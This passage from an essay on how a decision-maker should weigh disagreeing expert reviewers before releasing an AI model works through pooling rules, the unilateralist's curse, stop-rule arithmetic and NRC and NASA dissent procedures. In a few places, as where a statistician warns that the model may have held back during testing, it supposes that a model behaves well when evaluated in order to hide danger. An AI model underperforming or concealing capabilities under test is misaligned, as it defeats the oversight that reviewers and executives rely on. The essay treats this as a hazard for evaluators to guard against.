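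The appeal to private insight is the most relevant to AI testing, where a reviewer who has spent weeks with a model may have a sense of it that she can't fully explain. But her colleague may have one too. Richard Feldman imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking at the same lawn, where one plainly sees the dean and the other plainly sees nobody. Neither can share the experience, but both should lose confidence. The reviewer's private insight supports her view only if she has some reason to think it better than her colleague's, and having spent more time with the model might be such a reason.

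If self-trust entitled people to stand firm against an equal, it would seem to entitle a novice to stand firm against an expert, which hardly anyone accepts. The idea that evidence permits a range of answers is more promising when estimates differ slightly, but it doesn't help much when one reviewer's estimate is ninety times another's.

Conciliationism faces a problem because excellent philosophers disagree about it. Weatherson's *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* argues that a believer in equal weight must therefore be less than certain of equal weight, and that its advice then becomes incoherent. Someone who gives the theory only even odds should not split the difference exactly, as if he were sure of it. Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he is significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists accepted it, though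 he suspects he is a bit more confident than the view allows. The objection may damage equal weight as an exact formula for every case, but it does much less harm to the modest claim, which Kelly also accepts, that a qualified colleague's dissent is some evidence of a mistake.

### A manager choosing between experts

The executive isn't a peer of the virologists. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes the problem of experts judging one another from that of a novice judging between two experts who disagree. Scientists can test a colleague's authority against their own opinions about the subject, but a novice has no such opinions, or none she trusts enough to use.

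Goldman compares a novice faced with disagreeing experts to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use in the same way: the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals', how many other experts agree with each, what other people qualified to judge say about their expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

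Most of these ways of judging experts are weak when the subject is an AI model. The executive can follow some of the argument, and she may notice when a reply avoids the point even if she can't judge the science. If all ten reviewers work for the developer, they all have an interest in the release, which may make the objection of the four who said no more credible. Track records would be the best guide, but AI models have caused too few disasters to show which experts forecast them well. She can check smaller predictions, such as whether a reviewer correctly guessed the last model's score on a test before anyone ran it, but someone who predicts scores well may still predict attacks poorly.

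The philosophers' dispute is easier for someone who sees only the reviewers' numbers and not the evidence. Kelly grants that a third party who can't see the evidence, and who knows only that one of two equally well-informed people holds a credence of 0.2 and the other 0.8, can reasonably settle on 0.5. The equal weight and total evidence views therefore lead her to the same conclusion. The steadfast view doesn't apply to her, because she has no belief of her own to hold on to. She still has to decide how to combine the numbers and whether the reviewers are equally well informed.

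An executive can suspend judgment about whether a model is dangerous, but she can't avoid a decision about releasing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a doctor whose colleagues can't tell whether surgery or medication is better for a patient. The doctor may reasonably have no opinion about which is better, but the patient stays on medication while she thinks it over. Similarly, an executive who is undecided about a release is holding the model back in the meantime. Whether that is wise depends on what would be lost by the delay and what she might learn from it.

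### Two panels with the same average

Pooling means combining several experts' probabilities into one by a fixed rule. Suppose the executive asks ten experts how likely it is that releasing a model would cause a disaster. A disaster would be a loss of 10 units, and permanently stopping the release would be a loss of 1. The expected loss from going ahead is ten times the probability of disaster, so she should stop if that probability is above 10%.

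All ten experts on panel A say 5%. Nine experts on panel B say 0.5% and one says 45.5%. Three ways of combining their answers give different results.

| Rule | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 5%, go ahead | 5%, go ahead |
| Average the log-odds | 5%, go ahead | about 0.8%, go ahead |
| Follow the most worried expert | 5%, go ahead | 45.5%, stop |

If the executive averages each panel's figures, the disagreement in panel B doesn't affect her estimate, because its nine low figures and one high one add up to the same total as ten fives.

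To average log-odds, the executive turns each probability into odds, takes the logarithm of each, averages the logarithms and turns the result back into a probability. A probability of 0.5% is odds of 1 to 199, and 45.5% is odds of about 5 to 6. On this scale, nine experts who are almost sure that the model is safe pull the result far below 5%. The model can therefore look safer when the panel disagrees than when it is unanimous, even if the average probability is the same. Either averaging rule can also give one extreme opinion too much weight. One expert who says that the chance is exactly zero forces the log-odds result to zero, even if the other nine think disaster is likely. When the executive averages probabilities, one expert who is certain of disaster puts the result above 10% unless the other nine all say zero.

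Following the most worried expert on a panel of ten gives the disagreement as much weight as possible but ignores the other nine opinions. This approach also gets worse as the panel grows, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone with an unusually high estimate.

The rule she should use depends on how the experts arrived at their numbers. Simple averaging is correct if exactly one of them has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that one. If the experts hold separate pieces of evidence, neither kind of average is right. Nine people who all started at 5% and each found a different reason to think the model safe should together make her more confident of its safety than any one of them is.

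Pooling also ignores the policy analyst and the former regulator, who don't dispute the probabilities. But if the regulator persuaded the executive that a disaster would cause a loss of 25 rather than 10, her limit would fall from 10% to 4%, and she would stop panel A's model even though all ten experts agree on the probability of danger.

### What an inquiry could save

The panels differ in one way that the average doesn't show. Suppose the executive thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, and she can pause for an inquiry that will reveal which one is. Without the inquiry, she releases the model at an expected loss of 0.5, whichever panel she has.

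With panel A, the inquiry is a waste of time, because the answer is 5% whoever turns out to be right, and she would have released the model anyway.

With panel B, there is a nine in ten chance that the inquiry will support one of the confident experts, in which case she goes ahead with an expected loss of 0.05. There is a one in ten chance that it will support the worried expert. Going ahead would then have an expected loss of 4.55, so she stops instead and loses 1. Her overall expected loss is 0.145 with the inquiry and 0.5 without it, a reduction of 0.355. The whole reduction comes from the one case in ten where the inquiry changes her decision, which lowers her expected loss by 3.55.

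She should therefore pause if the pause costs less than 0.355. Suppose the cost of 1 for a permanent stop represents three years of benefits from the model, spread evenly. A two-month pause would then cost about 0.06, well below 0.355. Her estimate for panel B is still 5%, well under the limit for a permanent stop, so disagreement can justify a short pause even when the danger doesn't justify a permanent stop.

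The result depends on how likely the executive thinks the worried expert is to be right. If she puts that chance at 1% rather than 10%, the inquiry saves only about 0.036, and the two-month pause is no longer worth it. Anyone who trusts the log-odds figure of 0.8% is in effect giving the worried expert less than a 1% chance of being right. The executive therefore has to estimate the chance that a dissenter is right, which she could avoid doing if she looked only at the average.

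The value of the inquiry also depends on its accuracy. If it has a 90% chance of correctly determining whether the worried expert is right, it saves about 0.23. If it has only a 70% chance, it saves nothing, because even a result in the worried expert's favour would leave the estimate just under 10%, and the decision-maker would still release the model. A larger trial is therefore a poor reason to pause if nobody expects it to change the decision, however much the experts disagree.

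Even experts who agree may have good reason to run more tests. A test that showed directly whether the model would cause a disaster, rather than whose probability to trust, would save 0.45 with either panel. Such a test is usually impossible, because much of the danger depends on what people do with the model after its release. But tests can often settle a point on which the experts differ, such as whether the laboratory steps after planning are as easy as the epidemiologist thinks.

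The executive should ask for each expert's estimate in writing before they talk to one another, and again afterwards. According to conciliationism, the ten experts on panel B should move toward one another when they compare estimates. If they followed this advice, counted one another as peers and gave everyone equal weight, all ten would report 5%, and panel B would look the same to her as panel A. She would no longer see their initial disagreement, which was the information that made the pause worthwhile.

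### What one objection shows

Suppose ten reviewers each either pass a model or object to it. Each objects to a dangerous model 60% of the time and to a safe one 5% of the time, and they judge independently. Before the review, the executive thinks there is a 5% chance the model is dangerous. Exactly one reviewer objects.

Her estimate should fall to about 0.03%. The objection is strong evidence of danger, since a reviewer is twelve times as likely to object to a dangerous model as to a safe one. But nine others looked and didn't object, and each of their passes counts slightly in the model's favour. Overall, a lone objection is much more typical of a safe model. Nearly a third of safe models would draw exactly one objection from such a panel, because there are ten reviewers and each occasionally objects by mistake. Only about one dangerous model in 640 would, since a real danger would normally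 alarm around six of the ten. How many objections should stop a release is a separate question, because the answer also depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

This calculation assumes that all ten reviewers could have seen the danger. Suppose instead that, if the model is dangerous, there is an even chance that only one reviewer holds the decisive evidence. That reviewer objects 60% of the time, and the other nine object 5% of the time, as they would to a safe model. If exactly one reviewer objects, the estimated probability of danger is now about 4%, slightly below where it started and around 150 times the earlier figure. The nine passes are much weaker evidence of safety, because they might come from reviewers who could not have noticed the danger.

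If the executive were sure that only one reviewer would hold the evidence, and knew which one, who objected would matter more than how many did. An objection from that reviewer alone would raise her estimate from 5% to about 39%. An objection from one of the other nine, when that reviewer had passed the model, would lower it to about 2%. Similarly, a vote of everyone involved in the *Challenger* launch would have been a bad way to use what the booster engineers knew.

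The passes are also weaker evidence if they aren't independent. Suppose all ten reviewers could have seen the danger after all, but the nine who passed the model had read the same colleague's summary and adopted its conclusion. Their passes then count as one opinion, so the executive has one reviewer for and one against. Her estimate should be about 21%, roughly 800 times what it would be if the nine had each reached their own view, although the tally is nine to one in both cases.

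Kelly makes the same point about philosophers, using an observation from G. A. Cohen. Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation almost all accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that those trained at Harvard mostly rejected. Kelly thinks Cohen should sharply discount the numbers on each side, because many of these people believed what their teachers believed. Even if neither of two people copied the other, Kelly says, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence if they would predictably respond to the same evidence in the same way. This could easily be true of reviewers at one company who trained together and work from the same test results.

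Goldman also warned novices against simply counting experts, and David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that this is often a bad idea. But Goldman also holds, roughly, that followers who merely echo an expert add nothing to the expert's own opinion, and Coady argues that this isn't true in general. It might fail because someone who adopts a colleague's view may have chosen carefully whom to follow. The 21% figure treats the nine as pure copies, so it is probably too high for a real panel whose members at least read the summary critically.

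Test results can mislead a whole panel at once. The statistician pointed out that nobody had checked whether the model held back during the trial. If it did, all ten reviewers saw evidence that made it seem safer than it was, and it would be unsurprising for nine of them to pass it even if it were dangerous. They could have made the same mistake even if each judged the model independently.

The executive may be able to find out which situation she is in. She can ask the objector what evidence the objection is based on, show it to the other nine and have them vote again without consulting one another. If the evidence is decisive and the model is dangerous, about five of the nine should now object. If none do, her estimate should fall back toward 0.03%, though not all the way, because the nine will have heard the objector's interpretation along with the evidence and some may already have made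 up their minds.

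## The view that dissent should not stop the work

Suppose one of ten reviewers objects to releasing a model, and the other nine study the objector's evidence without changing their votes. The executive can release the model anyway or hold it back until the objector gives way. People who think dissent should not stop the work say she may release it, even over four objections, provided she has examined the evidence and believes the objectors are wrong. They think dissent should make her look harder, but that she should stop only if what the dissenters found justifies it.

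She can agree with this without holding the steadfast view. She can lower her confidence because qualified people object and still conclude that the release is worth the remaining risk.

### Judging the evidence instead of the vote

The executive, not her reviewers, has to answer for the decision. If the model helps someone commit mass murder, the public will ask her why she released it. If she holds back a model that would have helped doctors find a treatment sooner, patients could reasonably ask why she did. "Four of my ten reviewers objected" is a poor answer to either question, because it leaves out why they objected and whether they were right.

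Disagreement is also normal in research on anything new. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, observe that people often still disagree about a project after they have been fully briefed and had a chance to deliberate together. One of their examples is the gene drive, a technique that makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene. It might stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, but it might also damage the genetic diversity of wild species, and scientists disagree about both its usefulness and its risk. Stopping work whenever such a dispute remained open would prevent much research that would have turned out well.

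If any reviewer's objection can block a release, a developer in a hurry has a motive to choose reviewers who will not object. If objections are only advisory, it can invite its sharpest critics without giving them the power to stop the release. Giving reviewers a veto could therefore mean that executives hear less dissent.

### One veto among ten

Bostrom and colleagues make the best-known argument against letting one person decide for a group. In their model, several people all want what is best for everyone, and any of them can carry out a project alone. The project's true value may be positive or negative. Each person sees that value plus their own random error, and acts if the result is positive. The errors average zero, so nobody is biased.

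Suppose *N* people each estimate the value of a project, and any of them will go ahead alone if their estimate is positive. If the true value *V* is negative, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*, the chance that at least one of them wrongly goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone would go ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody does is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The average of the ten estimates is probably close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest one, which tends to get further from the truth as the group grows. Many people could have released rabbits into the Australian countryside in 1859,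 and it happened because one landowner, Thomas Austin, thought that a few could do little harm.

The same thing happens in reverse when a project needs everyone's consent and any one person can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse myth, in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to free the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. They also cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They call these cases "formally equivalent" to the first kind, with the sign reversed.

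If each of ten reviewers can block a release whose true value is +1, there is an 82% chance that at least one will block it by mistake. This can happen even if no reviewer is timid or unreasonable, because the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome.

In the model, a veto blocks too many good projects. Whether that is worse than occasionally letting a bad one through depends on how much harm the bad one would do, so the argument requires estimates of the harm on each side.

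### What a reviewer with a veto should do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could each start or block a project alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest three ways to do this. People can share their evidence and reasons, which sometimes settles the matter. They can adjust their own estimates to account for the curse. Or they can "comply in action, defy in thought", leaving the decision to the group while keeping their own opinion.

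A common reply, based on the second method, is that the unilateralist's curse affects only people who fail to allow for it. Experienced bidders at an auction know that the winner is usually the person who overestimated most, so they bid lower. Someone who could start a project alone can likewise require a larger apparent benefit before acting. In a version of the model where the true value is uncertain, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if the value looks higher than 0.54, and each of four only if it looks higher than 1.

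A reviewer on the panel whose single objection would block the release can reason in the same way. Her objection changes the outcome only if nobody else objects. In that case nine colleagues have found the model safe, and her own alarm is probably a mistake. With the figures used earlier, the chance of danger is 39% on her evidence alone but only 0.03% if the other nine have honestly passed the model, so she should keep quiet. But if all ten reviewers reason like this, nobody ever objects. Her colleagues' silence is then no evidence that the model is safe, and she should object after all.

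In equilibrium, alarmed reviewers object only some of the time. If the panel should stop any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, each alarmed reviewer objects a little under a third of the time, and the panel stops about 15% of safe models and passes about 12% of dangerous ones. Both error rates would fall to 1.2% if reviewers always reported their alarm and the executive stopped the release at three objections.

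The reply is therefore right that clever reviewers can escape the worst of the curse, but they do it by hiding what they know. Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that people can usually make the calculations this requires. In their model, a majority vote works better and comes close to the best possible outcome for a group of five. On a review panel, this would mean that all members vote honestly and no one has a veto.

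Their argument is compatible with pauses. One of their examples of a group overcoming the curse is the 1974 agreement by American microbiologists to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for going ahead. Many scientists agreed to the pause, which none of them could have imposed alone.

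### How many objections should stop a release

A stop rule sets how many reviewers must object before work stops. It can err by stopping a safe model (a false alarm) or passing a dangerous one (a miss). The table applies three stop rules to ten reviewers who judge independently, each with a 5% false alarm rate and a 40% miss rate.

| Objections needed to stop | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models passed | Chance of stopping at least one of five safe models |
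|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 0.01% | 92% |
| Two | 8.6% | 0.17% | 36% |
| Three | 1.2% | 1.2% | 6% |

Suppose the developer produces five safe models a year. If one objection is enough to stop a release, the developer will almost certainly have at least one model stopped each year, and on average it will have two. If each stop lasted two months, that would add up to four months of needless delay a year. A stop could last much longer, because the rule doesn't require a mistaken objector to change her mind. If it took three objections to stop a release, the expected delay would fall to about three or four days a year.

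The best rule depends on how much harm a disaster and a stop would each do. Suppose, as before, that a disaster does 10 units of harm, a permanent stop does 1, and one model in twenty is dangerous. Releasing every model without review would do an average of 0.5 units of harm per model. Stopping a model after one objection only reduces this to about 0.43, because it prevents nearly every disaster but also stops two in five safe models. Requiring three objections reduces it to about 0.07. If objections led only to a two-month pause that reliably settled the question and did 0.06 units of harm, the best number of objections to require would fall from three to two.

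The rule that lets any single reviewer stop the work is the best of the three rules only when a disaster is at least about 3,800 times as bad as a permanent stop. Someone who believes that a model could cause human extinction will think the disaster is at least that bad, so for them that rule is sound even on these figures. Hardly anyone could think it that bad for a coding assistant to leak customers' passwords. The case against a veto is therefore strong for ordinary hazards but weak for the kind that worries the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

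The figures in the table also depend on reviewers making mistakes independently. If one dangerous model in ten behaves well enough during testing to look safe to the whole panel, the one-objection rule passes 6% of dangerous models instead of 0.01%, and the three-objection rule passes 11%. The one-objection rule previously passed less than a hundredth as many dangerous models as the three-objection rule. Now it passes more than half as many, and its false alarm rate is the same as before. In that case, a better test would help far more than requiring fewer objections for a pause.

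In the extreme case, all ten reviewers would always vote the same way. The panel would then act as a single reviewer, stopping 5% of safe models and passing 40% of dangerous ones under all three rules. A real panel falls somewhere in between, and nobody knows where. The 5% and 40% are invented, and a developer would struggle to measure its own reviewers' rates because it has seen so few models that turned out to be dangerous.

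The table is also based on the assumption that every reviewer who objects has seen signs of danger. If that were true of all four objectors in the invented case, the executive should put the chance of danger at about 86%. That is far too high, because two of the four don't dispute the odds.

### The developer's own optimism

Armstrong, also at Oxford, accepted the argument about the curse and asked where it matters in practice. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he imagines a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, although many rivals may have looked at similar ones and given up, because many later stages of drug development are designed to find side effects. Markets work similarly, since most new businesses fail but society gains when people try. Such institutions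 make one person's overoptimism fairly harmless.

This argument supports going ahead despite dissent whenever later checks can catch a mistake. A developer has some of the protection that drug trials provide if it releases a model to a few hundred customers, watches how they use it and can withdraw it. Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download removes most of that protection, because nobody can recall the copies.

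But Armstrong thinks the curse still matters for rare and extreme disasters, for areas with weak regulation and for new technologies, and he wrote in 2016 that future AI would fit all three. He gives the example of researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them. When critics challenged them, they tended to rely on internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, which were not designed to deal with a small chance of a pandemic. He advises people in such a field not to trust their own first judgment that a project is worthwhile.

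That advice applies to the executive at least as much as to her reviewers. A veto rule means the most pessimistic reviewer can stop the work inside one company, but if several companies could build a dangerous model and each decides for itself, the most optimistic one will build it. A developer that cites the curse to overrule one worried reviewer should therefore also ask whether it is the only company in its position that thinks the model is safe to release.

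The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the advice to conform. It lists people who acted against the prevailing view and were right, among them Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided that a warning of American missiles was false. It argues that loyalty and the fear of punishment already hold back most dissenters, so a principle that discourages them further does harm. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle could make things worse if people already conform too much, though they suspect that this bias has weakened in science.

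An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013) goes further, calling it embarrassing that the principle of conformity seems to tell Galileo to obey the Church. It also warns that conformity could help already powerful groups act together. An AI company is one of these groups. Its staff have salaries, friendships and often shares in the company that give them reasons to agree, so many of them probably lean too far toward conformity already.

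### Dissent that somebody has paid for

People who can profit from a scientific disagreement have a reason to create one. Tobacco companies spent decades paying for research and publicity that made the harm from smoking look uncertain. Some fossil fuel companies and the groups they funded later did much the same for climate change. Both campaigns could succeed without winning the argument, because governments put off acting while the public and politicians thought scientists were still divided.

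In those cases the companies wanted doubt so that they could keep selling. If a rule had taken products off the market while experts disagreed about their safety, the companies would have had no reason to pay for doubt. To keep selling cigarettes, they would have had to convince nearly every qualified scientist that smoking was safe. Defenders of a pause can fairly say that the tobacco story supports them.

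But anyone who wants a product stopped could abuse the rule. A company whose rival was about to release a better model would need only one qualified person to object. If hundreds of people are qualified, a few will sincerely think that almost any powerful model is too dangerous, and the company could get one of them onto the panel without bribing anybody.

Some commentators suspect a similar motive in the companies' own warnings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suggest that the three may have self-serving reasons, but add that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) suggests the calls may be for show, and points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were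 both preparing to sell shares publicly. The TechCentral.ie column *The great threat from artificial intelligence* notes that a slower pace suits the leading companies because it keeps challengers away.

These articles establish a motive at most, and none of them shows that a company invented a hazard. They also concern executives who would like the whole industry to slow down. A reviewer who objects to her own employer's next model is in a different position, because she is opposing the people who pay her. The researcher whose warnings set off the September debate had quit his job at Anthropic to make them, according to Business Standard. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* describes a campaign of personal attacks on people connected with AI safety and reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees in October. Whatever the reasons for the firings, anyone at the company who was thinking of objecting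 will have noticed them.

An objection that is likely to damage the objector's career is more credible than one that carries no risk for her, because she has a reason to play down the dispute, whereas people who profit from it have a reason to exaggerate it. Her objection may still be mistaken, since people make sincere sacrifices for false beliefs, but the executive need not suspect that someone paid her to raise it.

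Fear of the consequences also changes the best stop rule. Suppose it silences half of the reviewers who would otherwise object, so that each speaks up about 30% of dangerous models and 2.5% of safe ones. The three-objection rule now lets through 38% of dangerous models, up from 1.2%. The one-objection rule lets through about 3%, and it stops 22% of safe models, down from 40%. A company that wants to be free to overrule a lone objector therefore has to make objecting safe, because otherwise two or three colleagues who agree with her may have kept quiet.

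### Risk estimates that nobody can check

The statistician votes no because he thinks the trial can't support any particular estimate of the danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity did, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from weak estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that governments should not use experts' estimates of the chance of extinction as grounds for restricting AI.

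They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can calculate from a reliable theory, but nobody has such a theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Astronomers combine these two methods for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts and some physics to estimate how often large ones occur. The third way is to offer her own judgment and ask people to trust her record.

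These personal judgments vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38%.

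Forecasters' track records can't show who is right, because scoring methods barely detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would report a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred, overstating it ten-thousandfold. On a standard scoring rule, an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better. Narayanan and Kapoor also think experts' estimates of AI risk probably run high, partly because people who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research.

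They argue that a government has to justify itself to the people it restricts, so it shouldn't limit their freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject limits on AI development, because they think those limits would probably make extinction more likely.

Their later essays make the case in terms of resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, from April 2025, sets out their general view of AI. According to the notes in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they want governments to reduce the uncertainty by funding research on harms in use and monitoring risks. Their May 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary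 Government Intervention?*, replies to a writer who thought AI's dangers justified restricting what companies may release. Downes, an education researcher who disagrees with the essay, quotes its objection that such measures restrict activity because of "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones".

The best answer to them came from a reader, Aryeh Englander, in a comment at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called. He suggested that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is negligible or that restrictions would increase it. He thought that governments should also look for policies that would still help if the risk turned out to be high. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, gave a similar reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that everyone who recommends a policy has some view of the odds, and that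 stating it as a number lets other people see how it changes when new evidence comes in.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their risk estimates, and that people who oppose the restriction do not. Anthony Aguirre would instead place the burden of proof on developers. The poor quality of the estimates can't settle which side should bear that burden, and whichever side does will usually lose while the evidence stays poor.

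Their argument is also narrower than the executive might hope. They say that risk forecasts may be useful to companies, and they object only when governments rely on them. They accept forecasts of events that happen often enough for people to check a forecaster's record. Some of her panel's disagreement can be checked too, since a larger trial could measure how much the model helps volunteers plan an attack, but it couldn't measure how many people will try to carry one out. The epidemiologist's 1 in 500 and her colleagues' 1 in 10,000 both include a guess about that number, so if the executive ignores the epidemiologist's figure because it is a guess, she has to ignore the other one as well.

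## The view that dissent must be answered before work goes on

The executive in the invented case can hold the release while somebody answers her objectors, so she doesn't have to either obey or overrule them. On this view, a single reasoned objection is enough to stop the contested step until a person who doesn't run the project has replied in writing. If the reply deals with the objection, the release goes ahead, even if the objector still disagrees.

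The hold covers only the disputed step, so if the statistician objects to releasing the model, staff can still use it internally. The case for the hold applies even if the objector is probably wrong, because until someone examines his reasons, the executive doesn't know whether she is about to make a mistake he has already spotted. Finding out usually takes only weeks.

Two American agencies have procedures of this kind. Both promise objectors an answer, though neither clearly makes the work wait for it.

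### Differing professional opinions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants in the United States. An employee or contractor who thinks the agency has taken a wrong position can file a differing professional opinion under a staff directive (NRC, 2023). The procedure covers only settled positions, such as a signed memorandum. While a document is still a draft, employees can use a separate procedure called non-concurrence.

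The objector normally has to talk to a supervisor first. If that fails, she fills in a form stating the position she disputes, her own view, what could go wrong if the agency ignores it, and what she would do instead. She can't file anonymously, but a manager can file for her and keep her name confidential.

The programme's manager checks that the objection qualifies, and a panel, normally of three specialists, then examines it. The objector can suggest members, and one of the three normally comes from her list. The chair usually works in a different office and can't be her boss or her boss's boss. As far as possible, nobody who helped to write the disputed position sits on the panel. The objector and the panel agree on a written summary of the issues, and the panel keeps to it. Its members must also disregard her qualifications and possible motives. Goldman told novices to consider both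 when experts disagree, but the panel's members are specialists who can judge the argument themselves.

The independent panel only advises. The head of the office that issued the disputed position, who has a stake in the outcome, usually makes the decision and must explain it to the objector in writing. A dissatisfied employee has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior staff official. Contractors can't appeal. The appeal decision is final, and the objector must carry out any work that follows from it, but she keeps her right to take safety concerns to the inspector general or to Congress.

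Filing an objection doesn't automatically suspend the disputed position. Managers are supposed to act "as appropriate" if the objection seems to involve an immediate danger to the public or bears on a decision pending before the commissioners. For drafts, the NRC (2020) tells managers to adjust schedules "to the extent possible" to allow time for an answer, but it lets them sign a document before the objection is closed. If the document goes to the commissioners, the objection form goes with it, so they at least know that someone on the staff disagreed.

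Under the 2023 directive, the agency aimed to decide an objection within 135 business days and any appeal within another 77. With the 15 days for filing the appeal, the whole process could take about eleven months. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) describes a revision in March 2026 that cut the first target to between 11 and 21 business days. Congress had told the agency to keep the delay from each objection in proportion to its importance for safety. Staff now rank each objection by safety significance, and those who handle it work on nothing else until they finish. In two trial runs with non-concurrences, the agency took an average of 7.5 business days. Two cases are too few to show whether the faster reviews are as thorough.

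Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. He didn't say how often the objector prevails. The low number is some evidence that a right to object wouldn't bring work to a standstill. But an objection at the NRC doesn't automatically stop anything, and people might file more often if it did.

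### NASA's formal dissent

NASA's procedure stems largely from the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The board that investigated the accident recommended an engineering authority with no responsibility for a programme's schedule or cost. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes the result at Goddard Space Flight Center. Engineers, safety staff and medical officers with delegated power, called technical authorities, report through a different chain from project managers. They also guide dissenters through the procedure.

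Anyone at NASA, whatever their seniority, may file a formal dissent once somebody has made a decision. NASA called this a dissenting opinion until 2020. Under *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of NASA slides, an engineer who would have chosen differently but "can live with it" had no dissent to file. She needed a sound rationale rather than "unyielding opposition", an issue important enough for senior managers, and a specific request that they record and resolve it. The issue didn't have to be safety, since a dissenter could also argue that a decision was bad for the mission or the project, according to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018).

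The two sides first agree on the details of their disagreement. Each then sets out the risks as it sees them, they identify the specific points in dispute, and a manager decides. A dissenter who doesn't accept the decision can appeal up the technical authority's chain. An engineer at Goddard would appeal in turn to the heads of her branch, division and directorate, the centre's director, NASA's chief engineer, the associate administrator and finally the administrator.

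Hyde and colleagues describe "churn", in which an argument drags on outside the procedure. Sometimes people hold up a decision by threatening to file. More often a programme has accepted a risk, and staff who disagree keep arguing without ever filing. Churn can also follow a formal dissent, if the dissenter keeps disputing the answer after taking it to a level she considered high enough. NASA's engineers therefore value the procedure partly because it brings arguments to an end, which a veto would not do. Hyde and colleagues don't describe an automatic stop or give any count of dissents.

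### An overruled objection to a shuttle launch

In June 2006, NASA was preparing the shuttle *Discovery* for STS-121, its second flight since the *Columbia* accident. Foam from the fuel tank had fatally damaged *Columbia*'s heat shield, and foam might still come loose from *Discovery*'s tank. At the flight readiness review, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, advised against launching until NASA had fixed the problem. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. NASA had to finish the International Space Station before it retired the shuttles in 2010, and he preferred to take some risk then rather than rush the last flights.

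Scolese and O'Connor stood by their advice but accepted the decision. They thought the foam threatened the shuttle more than its crew, who could shelter on the station and wait for rescue if the heat shield was damaged. The remaining question was largely whether to risk a very expensive spacecraft, and an administrator has a better claim to decide that than to decide how foam behaves.

*Discovery* launched on July 4 and landed safely 13 days later. That doesn't prove Griffin was right, because a safe flight was likely whether the risk of losing the shuttle was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The episode does show that two senior people could tell the man in charge not to launch, in time for him to consider it. But Griffin was also responsible for the schedule he was protecting, and nobody at NASA ranked above him. On the strict version of the view in this section, somebody else should have answered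 the objection.

### The empty Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on a test flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the crew and controllers had to recover four of them before the capsule could dock. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* describes the weeks of testing that followed. Engineers found that a Teflon part was swelling in the heat and blocking the propellant, but they couldn't tell how much use the thrusters could withstand on the way home.

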